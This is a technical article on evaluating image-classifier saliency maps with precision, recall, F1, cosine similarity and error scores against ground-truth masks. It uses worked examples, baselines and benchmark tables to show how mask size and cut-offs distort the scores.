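# Precision, recall and F1 for saliency maps: why false positives dominate and how the scores can mislead

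## Attribution maps, ground-truth masks and how pixels are counted

An attribution map is an array of numbers that shows how much each pixel of an image contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that scores an image for each possible class, such as "dog" or "tumour". If the network labels a photograph "dog", the map might have large numbers over the dog's head and numbers near zero over the lawn. Most software draws the map as a coloured layer over the photograph, so many researchers call it a heatmap. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, list three more names: sensitivity map, saliency map and pixel attribution map.

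Researchers use these maps to check what a classifier relies on. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on cows in fields but fail on a cow on a beach, and a good map should highlight the grass. There are many ways to compute a map, and they often give different results for the same image. A map that looks sensible to a person can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, whether or not a person would expect it.

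One way to grade an attribution map is to compare it with a ground-truth mask, a binary image with 1 at the pixels that should matter and 0 elsewhere. Precision is the share of the map's marked pixels that fall inside the mask. Recall is the share of the mask that the map marks, and F1 combines the two into one number. These scores are standard for classifiers and search engines, but using them on attribution maps requires further choices, including which pixels count as marked and where the mask comes from.

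### How the methods work

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Let F be the network and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) an input of n numbers. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of evidence. For photographs, the baseline is typically a black image. Not every method uses a baseline, and there is no agreed way to compute a contribution. Eight methods recur in the experiments.

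The plain gradient is the simplest attribution method. For each pixel, it takes the derivative of the class score, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, get all the derivatives from one backward pass through the network. A colour pixel has three values, so they keep the largest absolute value among its three derivatives.

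Integrated gradients repairs a blind spot in the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1. At x = 2, however, the function is flat and its gradient is zero, so the only input gets no credit at all. Their method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the image and adds up the gradients on the way:

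aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The resulting values sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the map shares out the whole change in output among the pixels.

SmoothGrad reduces noise in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues observed that the gradient can change sharply between images that people cannot tell apart, so they add random noise to the image many times, compute a gradient map for each noisy copy and average the maps. They saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

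*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the feature maps that a convolutional network computes from an image. Each feature map is a small grid that shows where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid in the last convolutional layer and uses that average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero.

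The other four methods need no gradients; they alter the image and record how the score changes. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one part of the image at a time. A large drop in the score means the covered part mattered. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) dims the image with many random masks, then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the class score high.

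LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It greys out random sets of superpixels, records the model's score for each altered image and fits a linear regression to the scores. The regression coefficients are the attributions. KernelSHAP also uses this regression but weights the altered images differently. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the weighting under which the regression yields Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be added.

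The maps differ a lot in how much detail they show. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad compute a separate value for every pixel, so their maps are fine-grained and often speckled. Grad-CAM is coarser because, on the VGG-16 network, it produces a 14 × 14 grid that is then enlarged to the size of the image. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) that such a map cannot show detail finer than one cell. An object that fills 1% of the image takes up only about two of the 196 cells. LIME is also coarse because it gives all pixels in a superpixel the same value, as *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) explains. KernelSHAP normally uses superpixels on images too. Occlusion maps can be no sharper than the patch used to cover parts of the image, and RISE maps tend to be smooth blobs because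 the random masks are enlarged from small grids.

### Three sources of masks

Researchers who generate their own images can make masks for them because they know which pixels determine the right answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, render scenes of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface and pair them with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is. The mask for that question is the sphere's pixels. Questions that involve counting or comparison have no single correct set of relevant objects, so Arras and colleagues build several masks for them, from narrow to wide. Even masking a single shape takes some judgement. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small tests for attribution methods, adds a contour to the mask, three pixels wide by default, to allow for networks that detect edges. Masks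 of this kind rest on the assumption that a network trained on the data learned to use the pixels the data's designers had in mind. That assumption may be wrong, since a network can perhaps tell squares from circles by the corners alone.

A designed model avoids that assumption. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand to make it count pixels of certain colours, so they know which pixels it responds to. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, build a classifier out of logical rules and trace each class score back to the input. Testing attribution methods this way means assuming that they behave on a hand-built network much as they do on trained ones. The tracing also requires judgement when a class depends on some pattern being absent, because somebody has to decide which pixels,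 if any, deserve the credit.

The third source is an expert's outline. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) compares maps with disease regions that experts annotated. Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, draw masks on the face using a coding system that links each expression to particular muscle movements. Boxes and outlines from ordinary photo collections serve the same purpose. Using any of these as ground truth assumes that the model relies on the evidence a person would use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept such annotations only as a proxy, because the evidence a model relies on is internal and need not match the outline. A survey by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes "fidelity", which is tested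 with masks that follow uniquely from how the data came about, from "plausibility", which is tested with human outlines.

### Counting pixels

Suppose for now that the map, like the mask, consists only of ones and zeros. Every pixel then belongs to one of four groups:

- True positive (TP): the map marks the pixel, and it lies inside the mask.
- False positive (FP): the map marks the pixel, and it lies outside the mask.
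- False negative (FN): the map leaves the pixel unmarked, and it lies inside the mask.
- True negative (TN): the map leaves the pixel unmarked, and it lies outside the mask.

"False" means only that map and mask differ at that pixel. It does not settle which of them is wrong about the model.

The hard scores follow from these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of marked pixels that lie in the mask.
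- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of mask pixels that the map marks.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN), the overlap of map and mask as a share of the area they cover together.

For example, an image might have 100 pixels, with 10 in the ground-truth mask and 20 marked by the attribution map, 8 of those 20 inside the mask. There are then 8 true positives, 12 false positives, 2 false negatives and 78 true negatives. Precision is 8/20 = 0.40, recall is 8/10 = 0.80, F1 is 16/30 ≈ 0.53 and IoU is 8/22 ≈ 0.36. The true negatives appear in none of these formulas. Two maps always rank in the same order by F1 and by IoU, because IoU = F1 / (2 − F1).

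### Normalising and cutting a graded map

Real attribution maps are graded, so a researcher has to turn them into ones and zeros before counting pixels. The first step is to reduce each pixel to one number. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to merge the values for the three colour channels and tried ten ways. The researcher also has to decide how to treat negative values, which mean, roughly, that the pixel counted against the class. Smilkov and colleagues note, however, that the sign of a gradient can depend on the scene. A dark ball on a bright background would give a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background would give a positive one. They got clearer maps from absolute values on ordinary photographs. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which scores maps of electrical signals, first converts all signed maps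 to non-negative ones.

Normalisation then puts maps from different methods on a common scale. Min-max normalisation, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues use, subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that the map runs from 0 to 1. Brandt and colleagues instead divide by the largest absolute value, which keeps the map between −1 and 1 and leaves zero at zero. The choice matters for signed maps. If the values run from −1 to 1, min-max normalisation raises a pixel with no attribution to 0.5. With either method, a few extreme pixels can squeeze the rest towards a single value, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile before displaying a map.

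The last step is the cut-off, the value above which a pixel counts as marked. Several rules are in use:

- Any non-zero value. This is the loosest rule, and it marks a pixel however faint its attribution.
- A fixed value. Selvaraju and colleagues cut at 15% of the maximum when they draw boxes around objects, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues cut at half the maximum, with 0.3 and 0.7 as checks. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) treats 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the common choices, but computes IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve.
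- A fixed share of the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues take the pixels above the 95% quantile, in other words the top 5%, as their sample of the object.
- The top K pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. Map and mask then mark equally large areas.
- A value computed from the map itself. Otsu's method picks the cut-off that best separates the values into a high and a low group. Gaya-Morey and colleagues use it, and so does *Winsor-CAM* (2025), which rejects a fixed 0.5 as a poor fit to the varied structure of the maps.

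### Scores for graded maps

Other scores use the attribution values directly or only their order. In the formulas below, a is the map's value at a pixel, g is the mask's value there, N is the number of pixels in the image, and each sum is over all N pixels.

| Score | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Soft precision | Σ\|a·g\| / Σ\|a\| | Share of the total attribution that lies inside the mask |
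| Soft recall | Σ\|a·g\| / Σ\|g\| | Average strength of the attribution over the mask pixels |
| Relevance rank accuracy | (top K pixels inside the mask) / K | Share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie in the mask, where K is the mask's size |
| Cosine similarity | Σa·g / (√Σa² × √Σg²) | Cosine of the angle between map and mask, each read as one long vector |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Σ\|a − g\| / N | Average gap between map and mask per pixel; lower is better |
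| Mean squared error (MSE) | Σ(a − g)² / N | The same with squared gaps, so that large ones weigh more; lower is better |

The two soft scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who combine them into a soft F1 in the usual way. If the values of a map add up to 20, and 5 of that lies inside a mask of 10 pixels, soft precision is 5/20 = 0.25 and soft recall is 5/10 = 0.5. When the map is binary, both formulas reduce to the hard versions. Doubling every value in the map leaves soft precision unchanged but doubles soft recall, so Zhang and colleagues first scale the map to between −1 and 1, which keeps recall from exceeding 1. Because the formulas use absolute values, a strongly negative pixel counts as much as a strongly positive one.

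Soft precision has many names, which readers can easily mistake for different scores. On maps without negative values, it is identical to the relevance mass accuracy of Arras and colleagues. It is also the energy-based pointing game, a graded version of the older pointing game, which checks only whether the single highest pixel lies inside the mask. *XAI-Units* calls it "mask proportion", and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* calls it "all saliency precision". The latter paper also uses "top saliency precision", which is hard precision after a quantile cut-off. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the complement, the share of attribution outside the mask, as the "false positive attribution rate".

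Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, is effectively a hard score. The map marks exactly as many pixels as the mask contains, so every false positive comes with one false negative, and precision, recall and F1 all take the same value. The "normalized correlation coefficient" that Gaya-Morey and colleagues use to compare heatmaps from different networks has the same formula as cosine similarity.

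## Eight maps scored against one small mask

A constructed example shows how much these scores can differ. The image is 100 × 100 pixels, and its ground-truth mask is a single 10 × 10 square. The mask therefore covers 100 of the N = 10,000 pixels, which gives a mask fraction q of 0.01. A distant bird in a photograph can easily be that small. The example uses only maps and a mask, with no network, and readers can check the results by hand.

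### Mask size and precision

Suppose a map marks a share t of the mask pixels and a share f of the background pixels. The mask contains qN pixels and the background (1 − q)N, so there are tqN true positives and f(1 − q)N false positives. In the formula for precision, N cancels:

precision = tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

Recall equals t for any mask size. In the next table, t stays at 0.9 and f at 0.1 while the mask shrinks.

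| Mask fraction q | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

The map separates mask from background equally well in every row. At q = 0.01, however, it selects 90 mask pixels (90% of the mask) and 990 background pixels (10% of the background), which is eleven false positives for every true positive.

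Dividing precision by its complement pulls the two influences apart:

precision / (1 − precision) = (t / f) × (q / (1 − q))

The factor t/f depends on the map, while q/(1 − q) depends only on the mask. At q = 0.01, q/(1 − q) is 1/99, so to reach a precision of 0.5, a map must select mask pixels at 99 times the rate at which it selects background pixels. If it finds 90 of the 100 mask pixels, it can select at most 90 of the 9,900 background pixels.

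A researcher can therefore raise precision by cropping the image. If she crops it to 20 × 20 pixels around the square, q rises to 0.25, and the precision of a map with the same t and f rises from 0.083 to 0.75. For the same reason, comparing precision between two datasets is risky when their masks differ in typical size.

F1 has the same problem, through its denominator 2TP + FP + FN. False positives dominate because they can reach (1 − q)N, which is 9,900 here, while false negatives cannot exceed the number of mask pixels, qN, which is 100. A single false positive lowers F1 less than a single false negative does, because a missed pixel also lowers TP. Starting from a perfect map, dropping 50 mask pixels reduces F1 to 0.67, while adding 50 background pixels reduces it only to 0.80. But adding 200 false positives, about 2% of the background, reduces F1 to one half, the same effect as missing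 two-thirds of the mask.

### The eight maps

Seven of the maps below contain only ones and zeros. The map with the faint background is graded, so its precision and F1 depend on the cut-off.

| Map | Marked in mask | Marked outside | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mask | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All ones | 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
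| One correct pixel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.10 | 0.0099 |
| 20 × 20 block holding the mask | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Faint background: 1 inside, 0.1 outside | 100 | 9,900 or 0 | 0.01 or 1 | 1 | 0.0198 or 1 | 0.71 | 0.099 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.01 |
| 1,000 pixels holding the mask | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 100 pixels, 25 of them in the mask | 25 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

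The all-ones map and the single correct pixel tie on F1 and on cosine similarity. Precision alone would give the single pixel a perfect score, and recall alone would do the same for the all-ones map. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the same problem using a neuron that responds only to pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 because it fits every picture that activates the neuron, but its precision is only 0.5. The label "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33. Low precision and low recall both reduce F1, so F1 alone does not show which one is low.

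MAE does separate the two maps, by a factor of 100, but it also ranks the blank map third of the eight, behind only the exact mask and the single pixel. The 20 × 20 block covers the whole object with a margin of a few pixels, yet its error is three times the blank map's. A binary map's MAE is (FP + FN) / N. The blank map misses every pixel in the mask, so its MAE is (TP + FN) / N, where TP and FN are the other map's counts. A binary map therefore beats the blank one only if FP is smaller than TP, that is, if its precision is above one half. Brandt and colleagues complain more generally that error measures such as MAE typically do not correct for the imbalance between contributing and non-contributing pixels.

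The blank map also leaves some scores undefined. Real methods can produce such a map. Grad-CAM, for instance, sets negative results to zero, so its map is blank when no result is positive. A blank map's precision is 0/0, and its cosine has a zero in the denominator. F1 is undefined if calculated as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because precision is undefined. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) points out that the formula based on counts gives 0.

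Software still has to return a score for a blank map, and conventions differ. Brandt and colleagues kept the cosine from failing by writing 0.000000001 into the corner pixel at the image's origin. Because cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of a map, that tiny value counts as much as a 1 would. The cosine is 0 here because the square lies away from that corner, but it would be 0.1 if the square covered it. Their precision-like score, which they call compactness, is 1 for a blank map. Such choices could substantially raise or lower the scores of a method that often returns blank maps.

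### A faint background

The map with 1 inside the square and 0.1 everywhere else has the right ranking of pixels and a clear gap between object and background. Its scores still run from nearly the worst to the best:

- With a cut-off of "above 0", every pixel counts as marked. F1 is 0.0198, the same as for the all-ones map.
- With a cut-off of 0.5, only the square remains, and F1 is 1.
- Soft precision is 100 / (100 + 990) = 0.092. Soft recall is 1, which makes soft F1 0.17.
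- Cosine similarity is 100 / (√199 × 10) = 0.71.
- MAE is 990 / 10,000 = 0.099, almost ten times the blank map's 0.01.

The choice of normalisation alone can decide this map's scores. Dividing by the largest value leaves the map unchanged. Min-max normalisation first subtracts the background value of 0.1, which turns the map into the exact mask and makes every score perfect. An adaptive cut-off also removes the background. *From Formulas to Protocols* (Pang and Zhao, 2026) describes a common one for comparing graded predictions with binary masks, which cuts each map at twice its mean. The mean here is 0.109, so the cut-off is 0.218 and only the square remains.

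The graded scores differ because some of them square the values. If the background has the value v, soft precision is 1 / (1 + 99v) and cosine similarity is 1 / √(1 + 99v²). A background of just over 1% of the maximum halves soft precision but leaves the cosine at 0.995. MAE grows in proportion to v, as does the attribution outside the mask, and it exceeds the blank map's MAE at the same 1%. MSE squares the errors, so at v = 0.1 it is 0.0099, slightly below the blank map's 0.01.

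All of these scores are calculated correctly, and which one to trust depends on what the background values represent. Someone viewing the map as a coloured overlay will see a bright square and should find the object easily. If the values are shares of the model's output, as with integrated gradients, 91% of the attribution lies outside the mask, and soft precision is the score that reflects this. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* uses soft precision because it is low for a diffuse map even when some of the brightest pixels fall on diseased tissue.

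### Cosine similarity and F1 as two kinds of mean

For binary maps there is an exact relation between cosine similarity and F1. Every value is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing, and each sum in the cosine formula becomes a count:

- Σa·g counts the pixels that both map and mask mark, which is TP.
- Σa² counts all marked pixels, TP + FP.
- Σg² counts all mask pixels, TP + FN.

Therefore

cosine = TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall)

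This is the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The binary cosine has acquired other names in other fields. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) treats it as the Fowlkes–Mallows index, and *The Normalization of Occurrence and Co-occurrence Matrices in Bibliometrics* (2015) compares it with the Ochiai coefficient, which has the same formula on binary data. (Subtracting each vector's mean first would give the Pearson correlation instead.)

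A harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric mean of the same two numbers, and they are equal only when the two numbers are equal. The size of the gap has a neat interpretation here. Let s be the number of marked pixels divided by the number of mask pixels. Recall divided by precision is exactly s, and a little algebra gives

F1 = cosine × 2√s / (1 + s)

The extra factor is 1 when the map and mask mark equally large areas. It is 0.8 for the 20 × 20 block, which is four times too large, and 0.2 for the all-ones map, which is a hundred times too large. The factor is the same for s and 1/s, so a map a hundred times too large and a map a hundred times too small can tie on both scores.

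F1 is thus cosine similarity with a penalty for marking too many or too few pixels, and this penalty can reverse a ranking. The map that marks 1,000 pixels has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.18. The map that marks 100 pixels and hits 25 of them scores 0.25 on both, so it ranks below the 1,000-pixel map by cosine similarity but above it by F1. The two scores also rank some real attribution methods differently.

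Both rankings are defensible. The larger map contains the entire object but is ten times too big, while the smaller map is the right size but misses three-quarters of the object. A radiologist who worries about overlooking tissue would probably choose the larger one, and a developer who wants to know which pixels to trust might choose neither. When two binary maps mark the same number of pixels, the one with more true positives scores better on precision, recall, F1, cosine and MAE. So if two of these scores rank a pair of binary maps differently against the same mask, the maps must differ in area, and it makes sense to check that first.

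### Cut-offs that maximise F1

Since the cut-off can move F1 from 0.0198 to 1, a natural idea is to pick the one that makes F1 largest. The condition for it is surprisingly simple. Let a map mark c pixels, and let K be the number of pixels in the mask. Then F1 = 2TP / (c + K). Now lower the cut-off slightly, so that the map marks m more pixels, of which a share p lies in the mask:

new F1 = (2TP + 2pm) / (c + K + m)

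The new F1 is a weighted average of the old F1 and 2p, where p is the fraction of newly marked pixels that lie in the mask. Lowering the cut-off therefore raises F1 if p is more than half the old F1, and lowers it if p is less.

Lipton and colleagues prove the general version for any classifier that scores each item. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are positive, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, that cut-off is never above 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) extends the result to the wider family of F-scores, which weight precision and recall unequally, and again relates the best cut-off to the best achievable score.

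As a result, whether an item should count as positive depends on all the other items. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 should count as positive if it has the highest probability in its batch. If there are many other items, all with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, the cut-off is 1/3, and the same item should count as negative. For attribution maps, there is therefore no reason to expect one cut-off to suit all images.

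Attribution values are not calibrated probabilities. A pixel with a normalised value of 0.4 does not have a 40% chance of lying in the mask, so finding the best cut-off requires the masks as well as the map. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020) tests methods that learn to locate objects from image labels alone. It searched for the best cut-offs on several datasets and networks and found that they varied widely between them. A fixed cut-off could therefore make one method look better than another even if its maps were no better.

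Suppose a map contains no information and ranks the pixels of the constructed image at random. Marking the top c pixels then yields qc true positives on average, and the expected F1 is 2qc / (c + K). That is 0.010 for 100 pixels, 0.018 for 1,000 and 0.0198 for all 10,000. The expected F1 always rises with c. Lipton and colleagues prove that any uninformative classifier maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, however rare the positives are.

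They also saw this in practice when they trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms and chose a separate cut-off for each term to maximise the average F1 over terms. For some rare terms the model had learned nothing useful, and these cut-offs fell close to zero. The model then assigned several such terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. An attribution method with a tuned cut-off could have the same problem. If the map is poor, marking nearly the whole image may give the best F1, and the map would then look diffuse even though the tuned cut-off caused the broad marking.

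On small samples, choosing the cut-off that maximizes F1 can also lead to marking too few pixels. In a 50 × 50 image with q = 0.01, the mask has 25 pixels. Marking everything still gives an F1 of 0.0198, but marking a single correct pixel gives 2/26 = 0.077. A random map has a 1% chance that its top pixel is correct, and when it is, a search over cut-offs will find a very high one that scores well by luck. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and find F1 particularly susceptible to it. They conclude that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone.

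### Scores of maps that ignore the image

The all-ones map is the natural yardstick for F1, because no other map drawn without knowledge of the mask has a higher expected score. Its precision is q and its recall is 1, so its F1 is

2q / (1 + q)

A map that marks every pixel has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), where q is the fraction of the image the mask fills. For the small square this is 0.0198, which any sensible map will beat, but it rises to 0.18 at q = 0.1, 0.67 at q = 0.5 and 0.95 at q = 0.9. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore impressive for a mask that fills 1% of the image, but worse than marking every pixel for a mask that fills half.

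van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, work out such baselines for a long list of scores. They consider every rule that labels a random share of the items positive and take the best expected result. For precision this is q no matter how many items the rule picks. For F1 it is 2q / (1 + q) and for the geometric mean √q, and in both cases the best rule labels everything positive. These are the values of the all-ones map in the table of eight.

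They regard beating this baseline as a minimum requirement, but standard methods do not always meet it. In a set of heart-disease records, 139 of 303 patients have the disease, so predicting disease for every patient gives an F1 of 0.629. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, both with default settings, scored lower.

Papers on attribution seldom report these baselines. An exception is *What You See is What You Classify* by Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022). They trained a second network, the Explainer, to produce a mask for each class that an image classifier recognises, and compared it with five other methods on two photo collections with outlined objects, VOC-2007 and COCO-2014. They also reported scores for three constant maps: all 0, all 0.5 and all 1. They computed IoU without a cut-off, taking the smaller of the map and mask values at each pixel as the intersection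 and the larger as the union. The results for a VGG-16 classifier follow.

| Map | VOC IoU | VOC MAE | COCO IoU | COCO MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0.337 | 0 | 0.296 |
| All 0.5 | 0.234 | 0.500 | 0.209 | 0.494 |
| All 1 | 0.337 | 0.663 | 0.296 | 0.704 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.288 | 0.295 | 0.256 | 0.332 |
| RISE | 0.286 | 0.430 | 0.255 | 0.472 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.292 | 0.426 |
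| iGOS++ | 0.241 | 0.298 | 0.204 | 0.309 |
| Real-time image saliency (adapted) | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.312 | 0.608 |
| Explainer | 0.380 | 0.254 | 0.316 | 0.298 |

On COCO, the blank map has the lowest MAE, just below the Explainer's, and it also has the lowest when the classifier is a ResNet-50. The all-ones map has a higher IoU than three of the six methods on VOC and four on COCO. With the ResNet-50 on COCO, it also beats the Explainer, 0.296 to 0.274. Stalder and colleagues warn that IoU may favour very large masks. Readers need the rows for the blank and all-ones maps to see how little some of the methods' scores mean.

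They did not compute F1, but one can recover it for the all-ones map. On a single image, the IoU of an all-0.5 map under their definition is q / (1 + q), which is half the F1 of an all-ones map. Doubling their average IoUs gives an F1 of about 0.47 on VOC and 0.42 on COCO. The all-ones map scored 0.0198 against the small square.

Mask size also matters when researchers average over images. Suppose a test set consists of one image with q = 0.01 and another of the same size with q = 0.5. One method gets the small mask exactly right and returns a blank map for the large one. Another does the reverse. Both have an average F1 of 0.5. Adding up the pixel counts of both images and computing F1 once instead gives 0.04 for the method that found the small object and 0.99 for the method that found the large one. Pang and Zhao show that the stage at which an evaluation combines images can change rankings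 as well as scores, and they want papers to state that stage as part of the protocol.

Constant maps are the weakest baseline because they ignore where objects tend to appear. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a stronger baseline for chest X-rays. They averaged all the masks in their training and validation data and used that average as the map for every test patient. They scored maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all cut-offs.

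For pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the average mask scored 0.142. Of eight attribution methods, only XRAI, which scores whole regions, was significantly better, at 0.224. Grad-CAM and two others did not differ significantly from the average mask, and the remaining four, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, were significantly worse. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465, and again only XRAI did better, at 0.519.

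A similar baseline does well on ordinary photographs. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* includes a baseline map that is the same for every image, a round blob in the centre that is brightest in the middle. On OpenImages photographs, its average precision, computed over all cut-offs, was 0.467. SmoothGrad scored 0.444 on average over three networks, the plain gradient 0.548 and integrated gradients 0.575, all after blurring that improved their results. The blob therefore scored higher than SmoothGrad and more than 80% as high as the other two methods.

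## Fourteen methods on a hand-built network: F1, cosine and error in conflict

For their 2023 benchmark, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev set the weights of a convolutional network by hand. They ran fourteen attribution methods on it and scored the maps with F1, cosine similarity, MAE and several other measures. SmoothGrad scores higher than the plain gradient on cosine similarity (0.77 to 0.47) but lower on F1 (0.31 to 0.55), and the two have nearly the same MAE.

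### How the network works

The network detects small patterns, which Brandt and colleagues call concepts, and combines them by logical rules. Filters detect the parts of each concept, and a later stage checks whether the right concepts appear in the right places. One class requires exactly one of two concepts, and another requires a concept to be absent from certain positions. To find out which pixels produced a class score, the researchers trace the score back through the rules to the concepts, their parts and finally the pixels. If a rule contains an "or", they divide the credit among the active inputs.

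At the last step, a pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. Each concept part includes a row of three pixels with values ½, 1 and ½, which the detector weights by 1, 0 and −1, so their contributions are ½, 0 and −½. These sum to zero, yet the two outer pixels count as contributing and the brighter middle pixel does not. Each part also has a column of two black pixels with weights 1 and −1, which contribute nothing because their value is 0. Brandt and colleagues added this "noise" deliberately, to make the network more like a trained one.

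If a concept counts against a class, they multiply by one minus the pixel value instead, which gives the credit to dark pixels.

The researchers built five versions of the model, each with its own test set of sixteen images per class. They made each image by inserting the concepts its class requires, then adding others at random while ensuring the image still belonged to only one class. The models classify these images with a loss of 0.0000. Each image starts as an 18 × 18 grid. The network contains a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in a small block, so the researchers expanded each grid to 36 × 36 pixels by placing each original pixel in a randomly chosen corner of a 2 × 2 block. The ground truth marks that corner, so a method has to credit the correct one.

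### The scores

Six of the fourteen methods are new in this section. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change how gradients travel back through the network, and both discard negative ones at each ReLU. SquareGrad and VarGrad use the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad, but SquareGrad averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights.

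The next table combines the main results. "Values" is the number of attributions per pixel, which is three when each colour channel has its own and one otherwise. "Rank" is relevance rank accuracy. The scores are averages over three runs, which hardly differed.

| Method | Values | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cosine | MAE | Soft precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
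| Gradient × input | 3 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| DeconvNet | 3 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| SquareGrad | 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
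| VarGrad | 3 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
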